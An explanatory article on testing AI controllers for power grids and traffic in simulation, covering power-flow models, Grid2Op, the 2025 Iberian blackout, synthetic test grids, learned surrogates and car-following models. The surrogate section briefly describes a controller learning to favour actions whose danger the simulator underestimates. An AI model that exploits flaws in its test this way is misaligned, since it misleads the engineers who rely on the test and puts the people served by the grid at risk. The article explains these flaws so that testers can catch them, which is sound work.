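# Scenario Generation and Realistic Simulation for Testing the Safety of AI-Controlled Infrastructure

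## What a simulated safety test consists of

A simulated safety test is a trial for software that may run part of a public network, such as a power grid, a city's traffic signals or a railway. The software controls a computer model of the network. Engineers simulate demand, weather and equipment failures, let the software respond, and record whether the power stays on or the traffic keeps moving.

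A simulated safety test has five parts. The *controller* is the software under test, which observes the network and chooses actions. The *simulator* computes how the network responds to those actions and to outside events. A *scenario* is one complete set of inputs to a run: the starting state, the demand, the weather, and the faults and their timing. An *operator model* simulates the people in the control room, who may overrule the controller, respond to its alarms or miss them. A *scoring rule* turns the record of a run into numbers. An *episode* is one run of a controller through one scenario, lasting until the scenario ends or the network fails. A serious test includes a great many episodes.

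### What the people who run grids and roads do

A power grid stores very little energy, so production has to match consumption at every moment. When consumption exceeds production, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal value (50 cycles per second in Europe, 60 in North America). If it falls far enough, protective equipment cuts off some customers to keep the rest supplied. A transmission system operator, the organisation that runs the high-voltage grid, is responsible for keeping production and consumption equal. The operator for most of Texas is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). It handles about 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its white paper on where it might use machine learning.

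Supply and demand must balance across the whole grid, and each line must also stay within its own limits. Electricity divides among all the available paths according to physics, without anyone directing it down a particular line. The calculation of how it divides is called the *power flow*. A line that carries too much current heats up and sags, and if the overload lasts, an automatic switch disconnects it. Voltages must also stay within a set range, and the generators must stay synchronized.

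Operators also prepare for losses that have not happened yet. The loss of a component such as a line or generator is a *contingency*, and a grid is *N-1 secure* if it survives any single one. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each carrying 60% of its limit. If one fails, the other has to carry 120%, so the pair is not N-1 secure. If operators don't correct this before one line fails, the other will disconnect too and push its load onto lines further away. Such a chain of failures is a *cascade*, and large blackouts often develop this way.

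There are only a few types of remedy, but they can be combined in very many ways. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, including staff of the French and Dutch grid operators, lists them: change how the lines connect, shift production between power stations, limit consumption, or use batteries. The engineers find the right remedy largely by hand, relying on experience and with little help from automated assistants. They try one in a simulation tool, look at the result and try another. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes how operators doing this work must move between several interfaces, select data streams and interpret simulation output, all under time pressure.

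The main tool for controlling road traffic is the signal phase, the set of movements through a junction that have a green light at the same time. Traffic engineers or their software set the order and length of the phases, and coordinate neighbouring junctions so that a group of cars meets successive green lights. They can also advise routes through roadside signs and navigation apps, but drivers, unlike most power stations, are free to ignore the advice. Streets have no formal N-1 rule, but a blocked lane can affect a road network somewhat as a lost line affects a grid, because cars move to the next street and fill that one too.

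### How much time there is to decide

| Time available | On the grid | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Under a second | Relays disconnect a faulty line, often within tens of milliseconds | A monitor in the signal cabinet sets the junction to flashing lights if conflicting greens appear |
| Seconds | Generators adjust their output automatically to hold the frequency | Signals extend or end a green |
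| Minutes | Operators relieve overloaded lines and update production | Signal timings follow the queues; signs redirect drivers |
| Hours or more | Planners choose which power stations will run and when lines close for maintenance | Planners prepare for roadworks and large events |

Most proposals for AI controllers concern tasks in the lower half of this table. Mussi and colleagues describe an assistant that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines in real time, which here means within minutes. ERCOT lists the same task among possible uses of learning controllers, along with choosing in advance which power stations run and restoring supply after a blackout. It also lists frequency and voltage control, which is one row higher in the table. Protection relays are poor candidates for replacement because they have to act before anyone could read a screen, and their rules are short enough for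 an engineer to check completely. The simulator still has to include them, since they will react to whatever the AI controller does.

When decisions must be made within minutes, the useful quantity is what Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a relay will disconnect an overloaded line in twenty minutes and a power station needs fifteen to change its output enough, the operators have five minutes to decide. A controller that finds the best action in the sixth minute has failed. Railway dispatchers face similar deadlines. They have minutes to change a train's speed, path or platform after an accident or a technical failure, but may have a few hours when the problem is a temporary obstruction.

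### One five-minute step

Tests of grid controllers commonly advance the clock five minutes at a time. Here is one such step, with invented numbers, starting at 14:00.

The controller observes the power grid through the simulator, which gives it the flow on every line, the voltages, the production and consumption at each point, the switch positions, and perhaps a forecast. For example, it might observe that one line is at 96% of its limit and demand is rising.

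The controller chooses an action. It might rearrange the connections at one substation so that part of the current takes another path, or it might do nothing, which is often the right choice. If the test includes a model of a human operator, the action goes to that model first, which may accept it, refuse it or take too long to respond.

The simulator checks each action against rules that imitate the limits of real equipment and staff. A switch that has just moved may have to wait before it can move again, and a power station can change its output only by a limited amount in five minutes. If an action breaks a rule, simulators often cancel it and continue as if the controller had done nothing. Grid2Op, an open-source simulator used in much of the research on learned grid controllers, has rules of this kind. Without this check, a controller could earn a high score with actions that no control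 room could carry out.

The simulator advances the clock to 14:05, reads the new demand and wind and solar production from the scenario, applies any fault due at that moment, and solves the power flow. Suppose the line is now at 88% of its limit. If it had stayed over the limit for too long, the simulator would have disconnected it and solved the power flow again for the remaining lines. That disconnection could have started a cascade.

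The scoring rule adds up the costs of each step, such as energy lost as heat in the lines and payments to power stations that had to change their plans. A blackout ends the episode and brings a large penalty.

A simulated day has 288 steps and a week has 2,016, so a switching action that looks good at 14:00 can cause trouble during the evening peak. A test has to run whole episodes because separate snapshots, each with its own correct answer, would miss this sort of mistake.

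### Kinds of controller

The oldest kind of controller follows rules or solves an optimisation problem. Relays are among the simplest examples. More complex ones are programs that search for the cheapest pattern of production that respects every limit, including those that would apply after a contingency. Engineers can state such a program's objective exactly, but the calculation is heavy. ERCOT reports that its program takes so long to run that staff have to restrict the scope of their real-time studies, and it suggests using machine learning to speed up the calculation.

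The second kind learns by trial and error. *Reinforcement learning* is a method in which a program improves its choices by acting in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receiving feedback. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action, and the *policy* is the rule it ends up with, which assigns to each state of the network an action or a probability for each possible action. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility network infrastructures*, give the standard formulation, a Markov decision process. If the network is in state $s_t$ at step $t$ and the controller takes action $a_t$, the next state depends on those two alone, and the controller receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total over an episode of $H$ steps:

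$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Real controllers rarely receive the full state. They get measurements, which can be late, missing or wrong. This matters for safety because a dangerous state can produce the same readings as a safe one. The same position paper covers this case with an extended model in which each state produces observations with certain probabilities.

It also helps to keep the reward, which developers choose to train the policy, separate from the scoring rule, which testers choose to judge it. If the two are identical, a flaw in the reward, such as too small a penalty for a blackout, carries over into the test result.

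The third kind is the *language-model agent*, a model like those behind chatbots, connected to tools it can call. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's request into calls to grid software, run the simulations and summarise the results. The agents leave the calculations to the software because a language model is a poor substitute for a power-flow program. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that including a numerical solver is becoming a central principle in the design of such agents. Its examples include Grid-Agent, which looks for violations of voltage and line limits and works out remedies, and DrAgent, which reasons through a fault step by step so that operators can inspect the diagnosis. ERCOT is cautious about language-model agents in general, citing scarce training data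 from the power industry, missing safety guardrails, poor adaptation to physical principles and cybersecurity risks.

### Degrees of authority

How much a controller is allowed to do is largely separate from how it works. A controller can *advise*, leaving the decision to a person; *act under supervision*, carrying out its own decisions while a person watches and can step in; or *act alone*. For example, simple relays have acted alone for generations, while some of the most sophisticated language-model agents are only allowed to advise.

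Mussi and colleagues report that rail operators are exploring two arrangements for rescheduling trains after a disruption. In one, the software detects the problem, chooses a response and carries it out, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, people and software both propose changes and check each other's proposals.

What a test must include depends on the AI's authority. A simulator and scenarios may be enough to test an AI that acts alone, but if the AI advises an operator, the two need to be tested together. The operator may recognise a bad recommendation before it causes harm, or miss a good one because it arrives among forty others. A test without an operator model has to assume how the operator responds, and usually assumes that they follow every recommendation immediately. This can make the AI look more dangerous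 or more useful than it would be in a control room.

### Why testing starts in simulation

The most obvious reason to test a controller in simulation is that a failed trial on a real grid causes a blackout for people who never agreed to take part. A cautious trial would also reveal little, because serious disturbances are rare on a well-run network. A new controller could work for a year without encountering one, which would be weak evidence of how it handles storms. How many runs it takes to put a bound on the probability of a rare failure is a separate statistical problem, but in a simulator engineers can run storms as often as they need.

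Grid operators keep years of records, but these show only what happened under the controllers of the time. Suppose the log of a past storm shows that the operators shifted production at 14:00 and an important line survived. The log does not show what would have happened if a new controller had left production alone. Data are scarcest for the dangerous states that a safety test needs to cover, because skilled operators work to keep the grid out of them. A simulator can run the same storm twice, once with each controller and everything else equal, so any difference between the runs is due to the controllers. The comparison is only as good as the model of the grid.

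The records also have more ordinary defects. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent, dispersed and hard to access, and notes that some errors in the input data for its market prices could go unnoticed for more than six months. Anyone who builds scenarios from such records has to clean them first.

### How much AI controls in late 2026

Power grids use AI mostly for forecasting, inspection and advice. The machine learning ERCOT was using in August 2025 predicted the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, up to a week ahead. A tool to detect faulty market prices was in development. The white paper mentions uses closer to controlling the grid only in a list of possibilities that it calls preliminary. It attributes the slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining what the models do.

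That was more than a year ago, but newer accounts are similar. In October, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which maintenance to do first, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back broader use. One expert in the article doubts that most utilities could trace what an AI system had done and why. In September, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file a full inventory of their AI systems within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, which covers the order, gives examples of AI use that include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of trees near power lines.

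Language-model agents have entered the control room as assistants. GAIA, a grid-dispatch agent reviewed in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, is explicitly advisory and leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* treats human oversight as a requirement because grids are critical infrastructure under the EU's AI Act. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* announces field experience from the California grid operator and a US national laboratory, among others. OATI sells software to this industry and has good reason to emphasize progress, yet the danger it names is still one posed by an advisory system, a wrong recommendation that leads to an outage. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding more AI tools to manage grid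 operations and support operators in real time.

None of these accounts describes a learned policy or a language-model agent that switches high-voltage equipment without human approval. Such a system could still exist, since even New York's regulators had to order an inventory to find out what their utilities were running.

In air traffic control, supervisors still decide by themselves when to split or merge the sectors of airspace that each team handles. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed system that would either recommend these changes or make them automatically. By contrast, adaptive road signal systems such as Britain's SCOOT and Sydney's SCATS have adjusted green times from detector readings since around 1980, without anyone approving each change. These systems use rules and optimisation, so a city that replaced one with a learned policy would give the same authority to software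 whose behaviour is much harder to understand.

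## How a power grid is simulated

Grid simulators differ mainly in how much physics they include. The simplest solve one set of linear equations for the flow on each line, and the most detailed follow the voltage waveform in steps of microseconds. Training and testing take so many steps that most tests of learned controllers use simulators near the simple end, which limits the failures those tests can find.

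### Power flow

High-voltage grids mostly use alternating current, so the voltage at each point rises and falls in a wave. The waves at different points run slightly ahead of or behind one another, and engineers express this lead as an angle, $\theta$. Active power, the kind that does useful work, flows from the point that is ahead to the point that is behind. In the simplest model, the flow on the line between points $i$ and $j$ is

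$$P_{ij} = b_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $b_{ij}$ measures how easily the line carries power. Power into each point must also equal power out of it. Together these conditions form a system of linear equations, which a computer solves almost instantly. Engineers call this the *DC approximation* because the equations resemble those for direct current.

In a simple example, three identical lines join three points in a triangle. A power station at corner 1 produces 90 megawatts (MW), customers at corner 3 consume 90 MW, and corner 2 neither produces nor consumes power. All the power that reaches corner 2 must also leave it, so its voltage angle lies halfway between the other two. Each line of the detour through corner 2 therefore has half the angle difference of the direct line and carries half as much power. The direct line carries 60 MW and the detour carries 30 MW.

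If every line has a limit of 70 MW, no line is overloaded, and a test that checked only present flows would pass this grid. But if the direct line fails, all 90 MW takes the detour, which puts its lines 20 MW over their limit. A relay then disconnects one of them and the customers at corner 3 lose their supply, so the grid is not N-1 secure. Operators could make it secure by running a second power station at corner 3 at 20 MW, which leaves only 70 MW to cross the grid, but they would pay for this every day, whether or not a line fails.

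The DC approximation leaves out voltage, reactive power and losses. The full AC equations include them. For every point $i$,

$$P_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right)$$

$$Q_i = \sum_j V_i V_j \left(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}\right)$$

Here $V$ is the size of the voltage and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle difference $\theta_i - \theta_j$. $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the active and reactive power that enter the grid at point $i$. The constants $G_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ describe the lines. $G$ comes from their resistance and $B$ mostly from their magnetic and electric fields. If every voltage is at its nominal value, resistance is zero and the angles are small, the first equation becomes the DC approximation. In the triangle, corner 1 has to send slightly more than 90 MW because the lines' resistance turns some of the power into heat.

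These equations are nonlinear, so a solver starts from a guess and repeatedly improves it. Sometimes it finds no solution. The grid may have no steady state under those conditions, as in a voltage collapse, or the initial guess may have been poor. The DC approximation gives an answer for almost any connected grid, including one that could not operate.

Reactive power is harder to picture. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, describes it as energy that coils and capacitors borrow from the grid and return twice in every cycle. On average it does no useful work. By convention coils consume reactive power, which lowers the voltage around them, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage. The amount that a line carries from a sending end at voltage $V_s$ to a receiving end at $V_r$ is roughly

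$$Q \approx \frac{V_r\,(V_s - V_r)}{X}$$

where $X$ grows with the line's length. Sending much of it a long way would take a large voltage difference, which the limits forbid, so operators have to control voltage with equipment close to the problem.

A line also acts as both a coil and a capacitor. The capacitor effect depends on voltage and hardly changes, while the coil effect grows with the square of the current. A line therefore lowers the voltage when heavily loaded and raises it when lightly loaded. Bialek notes that operators often switch off some lines at night to stop voltages from rising.

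### Grid2Op

Grid2Op tracks simulated time, applies the rules and passes each new situation to a separate power-flow solver, because it contains no grid equations of its own. The French grid operator RTE developed it for a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, in which a controller ran a 118-point grid for a week at a time in five-minute steps.

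A controller in Grid2Op can act in four ways:

- Change the topology, by switching lines on or off or by splitting a substation into two electrically separate parts.
- Change how much power stations produce.
- Charge or discharge batteries and pumped storage.
- Adjust voltages, through the settings of generators or through coils and capacitors attached to the grid.

The first kind, topology changes, gives the controller most of its options. The 2020 grid offered more than 70,000 discrete actions. Marot and colleagues describe topology changes as cheap and production changes as costly. But the effects of topology changes are hard to guess. In the triangle, for example, the detour carries only 30 MW, yet opening it would push the direct line to 90 MW.

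Grid2Op uses two rules to imitate the relays that protect lines. It disconnects a line that stays overloaded for longer than an allowed time, and it disconnects a line at once if the flow is far above the limit. If the triangle lost its direct line and the allowed time were two steps, the controller would have about ten minutes to bring the flow on the detour back below 70 MW. In the 2020 competition, a controller had to wait a few hours before it could reconnect a line lost to a fault, and it could take only a limited number of actions at once. A controller can try out an action on the present state before taking it, much as operators do with their own study tools, but it cannot see future demand or faults.

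An episode ends in a blackout if any customer or generator loses its connection, if the grid splits into separate parts, or if the solver finds no solution. This is much stricter than reality, where operators shed some load to keep the rest of the grid running and grids routinely lose generators. Recent versions of the Grid2Op package, whose latest release dates from October 2026, include an option to detach loads and generators.

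The default solver is an open-source program called pandapower. Users can replace it with a faster C++ version or with industrial software. They can also use the DC approximation for early training and the AC equations for the final test. Speed matters a great deal. The organisers of the 2020 competition eventually limited each controller to 30 minutes of running time. That limit appears to have covered all 24 test weeks, so a controller that completed them would have had about 37 milliseconds for each step.

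Grid2Op deliberately leaves out the fast automatic controls. Its documentation limits it to decisions that a person could take today, about once a minute. The documentation does not list the controls this excludes, but on a real grid they include the governors that hold the frequency, the voltage regulators on generators, the control loops inside solar and wind plants, and most protection other than the overload relays just described. A user could restore some of these by attaching a more detailed solver. With the usual solvers, the grid jumps from one steady state to the next without a check that the transition was safe. The documentation describes Grid2Op as a research testbed that has not been tested in production.

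### Between two steady states

When a power station fails, the remaining generators make up the difference for the first moments by giving up energy stored in their heavy rotors. The *swing equation* gives the rate at which the frequency falls as a result:

$$\frac{2H}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt} = \Delta P$$

$\Delta P$ is the surplus of production over consumption, as a fraction of the generators' capacity, and $f_0$ is the normal frequency. The inertia constant $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the rotors could supply full output. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with $H = 5$ seconds loses 5% of its generation. The frequency at first falls by $0.05 \times 50 / (2 \times 5) = 0.25$ Hz per second. If nothing slowed the fall, after four seconds it would reach 49 Hz, which is about the frequency at which many grids begin to cut off customers automatically. But governors start to raise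 the output of other power stations within a few seconds. A simulator with five-minute time steps can't show whether they act quickly enough.

Frequency also differs slightly from place to place, because each rotor swings against the others. Bialek compares the rotors to balls joined by elastic strings: cut one string and the rest start to bounce. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening*, use a linear version of the swing equation for every point of the grid:

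$$m_i \ddot{\theta}_i + d_i \dot{\theta}_i + \sum_j \beta_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j) = p_i$$

The first term is inertia, the second is damping, and the third is the power that flows out along the lines. When the grid is at rest, the first two terms vanish, leaving the DC approximation.

A steady-state solution leaves out the swings that follow a line failure, as the triangle shows. Suppose there are heavy rotating machines at corners 1 and 3 and the direct line fails. For the detour to carry all 90 MW, the angle between those corners has to triple, and the rotors overshoot the new angle. With no damping, the flow on the detour would swing between 30 MW and 150 MW, around the 90 MW that a steady-state solver reports. On a real line, the flow varies with the sine of the angle, so it has a maximum, and machines that swing too far past that point fall out of step with each other. The linear equation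 has no such maximum, so it cannot show this loss of synchronism.

Voltage has dynamics too, and the order of events matters more than any single number. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), revised after the official investigation ended, gives typical response times. Inverters, the electronics that connect solar and wind plants to the grid, can correct the voltage within tens to a few hundred milliseconds if their owners have set them to. Generators' regulators take a few hundred milliseconds. A transformer that adjusts its own ratio waits 30 to 120 seconds before each step. An overvoltage relay may disconnect a plant after a second, after 50 milliseconds or with no delay, so only the fast controls can act first.

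Many inverters run at a *fixed power factor*, so their reactive power is a constant share of their active power and is not adjusted to correct the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the share is about 20%. If such plants are absorbing reactive power and reduce their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 megavars (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) less, and the voltage rises even if it was already too high.

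Engineers study such events with *RMS simulation*, which calculates the size and angle of the voltage wave in steps of milliseconds. *Electromagnetic transient* (EMT) simulation calculates the wave itself and takes even longer to run.

### Which simulator could have reproduced the Iberian blackout?

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to the trade site Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, had 49 experts investigate. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first blackout in Europe caused by overvoltage.

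The events that led to the collapse began with two bouts of oscillation in the half hour before it. An inverter-based plant caused the first, at 0.63 Hz, and the second, at about 0.2 Hz, was a familiar swing of Iberia against eastern Europe. Operators damped them by reconnecting ten lines, reducing exports and switching off some of the coils that absorb reactive power. These steps raised the voltage because they left the lines more lightly loaded or reduced the absorption of reactive power.

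From 12:32:00, large renewable plants operating at fixed power factor cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbed faster. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, which removed 355 MW of generation and 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption and pushed up the voltage at other plants. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces in the next two seconds. By 12:33:21 Iberia had lost synchronism with the rest of Europe and the AC lines to France had opened. Automatic load shedding worked as intended, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that it was designed for shortages of generation and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage.

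| Simulator | What it computes | What it could show of 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| DC power flow | Active power on each line | Falling line loads; no voltages |
| AC power flow | Voltages, reactive power and losses at rest | Part of the voltage rise |
| Linear swing equations | Angles and frequency over seconds | Swings between regions; no overvoltage |
| RMS simulation with relays and plant controls | Voltage, angle and frequency in milliseconds | The trips and the loss of synchronism, if the settings are right |
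| EMT simulation | The voltage wave itself | The same, plus very fast interactions between inverters |

Grid2Op with its usual solvers belongs in the first two rows. Its overload rules would have had little effect, because the trouble arose when lines were too lightly loaded. Judged by line loads alone, the operators' reconnections and export cuts would even have seemed to make the grid safer. Under the default rules, the loss of the first generator would have ended the episode, so the simulator would have recorded a blackout but no cascade.

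AC power flow does better, but it can still miss most of a voltage rise. The voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kilovolts (kV) in about a minute, and Albustami and Taha report that the Expert Panel's static models reproduced only 3 to 4 kV of that. A static check of the 400 kV grid would also have missed the problem, because the voltage there was 417.9 kV just before the Granada transformer disconnected, below even the 420 kV limit that Portugal applies. The relay that disconnected the transformer was measuring its 220 kV side, where the voltage was higher relative to its nominal value.

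A simulator that tracked only frequency would have led its users to the wrong remedy for the Iberian blackout. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values", although commentators blamed a lack of inertia.

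The remaining option is RMS simulation with the relays included. Albustami and Taha ran one on a synthetic grid of 2,000 points, to which they added solar and wind plants that matched the size and absorption of those that disconnected first in Spain. The original grid was too robust. In 57 runs of it and its variants, at most a few plants disconnected, and the area never separated from its neighbours. They then made ten changes to make it more like the Iberian grid that day, including fewer conventional generators, weaker links to the neighbours, a surplus of reactive power and rooftop solar panels that switch off at high voltage.

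This time the first plant disconnected after 15.2 seconds, and 14 more followed within the next two seconds. The area separated from its neighbours at 19.2 seconds, and load shedding then raised the voltage further. The most useful runs changed one condition at a time. No plant disconnected when the plants' inverters were set to control voltage, or when their overvoltage relays were removed. In the run without relays, a slowly growing oscillation still caused the area to separate, but only after 84 seconds, and the area kept operating on its own.

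So the right type of simulator includes the mechanism behind the event, but it would not necessarily have predicted the event, since Albustami and Taha knew what they were looking for when they chose the ten changes. Their model also lost generation faster than Spain did, and a different plant disconnected first. The voltage rose more slowly than in reality, by 10 kV in 48 seconds in a run where no plant disconnected during the rise, so even the dynamic model left something out. Unmeasured equipment may be part of what was missing. Power Magazine describes rooftop systems below 1 MW as largely unmonitored, and Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, lacked the information to assess load shedding in the local distribution networks.

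Not knowing the exact relay settings is a further obstacle. Albustami and Taha also tried to certify that particular events would cause no further trips on four smaller test grids. When they assumed that each relay's threshold was uncertain by 1% of nominal voltage (4 kV on a 400 kV line), they lost every certificate on two of the grids and all but one on a third. The panel found that many plants in Spain had settings that diverged from the rules, so a simulation that assumed plants followed the rules would have been wrong about when those plants disconnect.

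Simpler simulators are adequate for some other disturbances. In July 2025, a broken wire disconnected a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic, nearby generation then fell unexpectedly, and other lines were overloaded within minutes (ENTSO-E, *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic*, 2026). Power flow in five-minute steps can represent most of that sequence. Passing thousands of Grid2Op episodes is therefore some evidence that a controller can handle disturbances like the Czech one, but almost none that it can handle disturbances like the Iberian one.

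### Where the test networks come from

Few researchers can test on a model of a real grid. *Power transmission grids modeling* (Gillioz) gives technical and legal reasons for this, and notes that the data operators do publish are often too coarse to use. Detailed maps of a grid's weak points would also help attackers.

The traditional substitutes are the IEEE test cases, small networks that engineers have shared for decades. One of them, the 118-point grid of the 2020 competition, is based on part of the American Electric Power system in the early 1960s. The original data contain no limits on line flows, so researchers who study overloads have to add their own, and two papers on "the IEEE 118-bus grid" may well have tested grids with different limits.

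Larger networks are usually synthetic. Albustami and Taha's 2,000-point grid covers the area of Texas, but its lines are invented. People who build such grids typically start from public data, placing demand where people live and power stations where registers list them. They group these into substations and draw lines between the substations until the network resembles real ones. Then they adjust it until the AC equations have a solution and the loss of any single line causes no serious overload. Other models stay closer to a real grid. Gillioz uses an open model of continental Europe with 7,822 lines, 553 transformers and 815 generators, and fills it with artificial production and consumption series. Some grids have to be synthetic because they don't exist yet, such as the future Dutch system in *Synthetic Digital Model for Stability Performance Assessment*.

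To check realism, engineers compare a simulated network's statistics with those of real grids, such as how many lines meet at a substation, how long the lines are and how heavily they are loaded. A network can pass these checks and still behave unrealistically in the seconds after a fault. In the data for the 2,000-point grid, 250 of the 334 generators in operation had no model of the equipment that regulates their voltage, so Albustami and Taha had to give them a generic one. Even after they made the connecting lines 15 times weaker, their simulated area swung against its neighbours at 0.47 Hz, whereas Iberia swings at 0.2 Hz. A third test grid had a slowly growing instability before anyone disturbed it.

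Matching averages also reveals little about where a grid will break. The Iberian cascade began at one transformer with an unfortunate setting, and a synthetic grid has settings like that only if someone deliberately includes them. Tests on synthetic grids can compare controllers and expose recurring mistakes, but they provide little evidence about how safe any particular country's network would be.

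### Detail against the number of runs

Detailed simulation is so slow that it limits what a test can cover. Albustami and Taha needed 810 seconds on one processor core to simulate 53 events on the 2,000-point grid, each covering about two seconds of grid time. At that rate, a simulated week would take more than 50 days. The 2020 competition's time limit works out to 75 seconds per simulated week, on a much smaller grid and without dynamics. A commercial program might be many times faster than research code and still not close that gap.

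Control rooms have the same problem. EPRI, the American utilities' research institute, describes tools that check contingencies and stability automatically, for example every five or ten minutes. The Iberian voltage rise and collapse took less than 90 seconds, so a tool like this would have had to recognise the danger before the rise began.

One answer is to run a fast model on every case and a detailed one on the cases that look worst. Albustami and Taha built a screening method for this that solves exactly for the jump in voltage at the moment of an event and uses linear equations for what follows. Across 185 events on the four smaller grids, it took 9 to 42 times less computing than full simulation. It flagged all 55 events that caused further trips and five that did not. When they simulated the events in the order it ranked them, they found every dangerous one within the first 31%.

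The method timed the first trip to within 45 milliseconds but overpredicted the later stages of a cascade, which accounted for 258 of its 264 false predictions. A single accuracy figure would not show this difference. One event that the method had certified as safe for two seconds disconnected all four plants shortly after that period ended. These errors are relative to a fuller simulation of the same modelled grids, so the errors against a real grid are unknown.

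Almada and colleagues simplify further for speed. Their linear swing model holds every voltage fixed, ignores losses, and represents a short circuit on one of a line's three wires as a temporary one-third reduction in the line's strength. They add random fluctuations during the fault, which changes which lines appear to be at risk on the 118-point grid. They note that they chose the size of the fluctuations themselves and have not shown that the resulting probabilities are more accurate. Engineers can use a model like this to choose which faults to study in detail, but it cannot show that a fault of the Iberian kind is harmless, because it does not simulate changes in voltage.

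A *learned surrogate*, usually a neural network, saves time by predicting the solution of a power flow directly, without the iterations a solver needs. It is trained on a large set of solved power flows. A computer can use it to evaluate thousands of grid states at once, which helps both in training a controller and in searching for its failures. However, its predictions may violate the power-flow equations. For example, the predicted power flowing into a point may not equal the power flowing out.

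Developers often report a surrogate's average error, which is a poor measure for a safety test. Suppose a surrogate is accurate to within 2% and the true flow on a line of the triangle is 69 MW. The surrogate's estimate could be as high as 70.4 MW. Above 70 MW the simulator starts counting towards a disconnection, so the error can cause a simulated cascade that the true flow would not have caused. If the true flow is 71 MW, an error in the other direction can hide a real cascade. Errors also tend to grow in states unlike the training data, which for most data sets means a grid that has already lost several lines.

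A controller trained against a surrogate can also learn to favour actions whose danger the surrogate underestimates. Testers can catch much of this by rerunning episodes with a conventional solver. They need to include a random sample of the episodes that looked safe, because rerunning only the failures would never reveal a blackout that the surrogate had missed.

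## How road, rail and air traffic is simulated

Unlike electricity, which obeys equations that engineers agree on, road traffic depends on how people drive and which routes they choose. A road simulator relies on assumptions about both, and an error in either can invalidate a safety test. Trains and aircraft follow plans and take instructions from control centres, so their movements are easier to simulate, but their controllers fail in different ways.

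### Three levels of detail

A *macroscopic* model treats traffic as a fluid. It tracks the density of vehicles on each road and their average speed, and multiplies the two to get the flow. For example, at 20 vehicles per kilometre and 90 km/h, a lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour. The model can show where a jam starts and how far back it grows, and it runs fast enough to cover a whole region. But it doesn't represent individual vehicles, so it cannot show a near miss.

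A *microscopic* model moves each vehicle separately, often in one-second steps. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) prefer this kind of model for comparisons with measurements because a simulated detector can record each passing car, as a wire loop in a real road does. Signal controllers rely on such detectors, so tests of learned signal controllers mostly use microscopic models.

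*Mesoscopic* models come in between. They track vehicles or small groups of them, but move them by simpler rules, for example from one queue to the next. These rules save computing time but limit what the models can be used to test. SUMO, an open-source simulator from the German Aerospace Center, has both a microscopic and a mesoscopic mode. According to SUMO's *Traffic Lights*, the mesoscopic mode does not support actuated signals, which lengthen a green while cars keep arriving. A tester who uses this mode to cover a whole city therefore cannot compare a learned controller with actuated signals.

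### How a simulated driver follows the car ahead

The core of a microscopic model is a car-following rule, which sets each car's acceleration from its own speed and the car in front. Treiber and colleagues' rule, the *Intelligent Driver Model*, is

$$\dot{v} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead and $\Delta v$ the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver wants a gap of $s^*$ and brakes when the actual gap is much smaller. For motorways, Treiber and colleagues set $v_0$ to 120 km/h, the time gap $T$ to 1.6 seconds, the maximum acceleration $a$ to 0.73 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate $b$ to 1.67 m/s². The gap between stationary cars, $s_0$, is about 2 metres.

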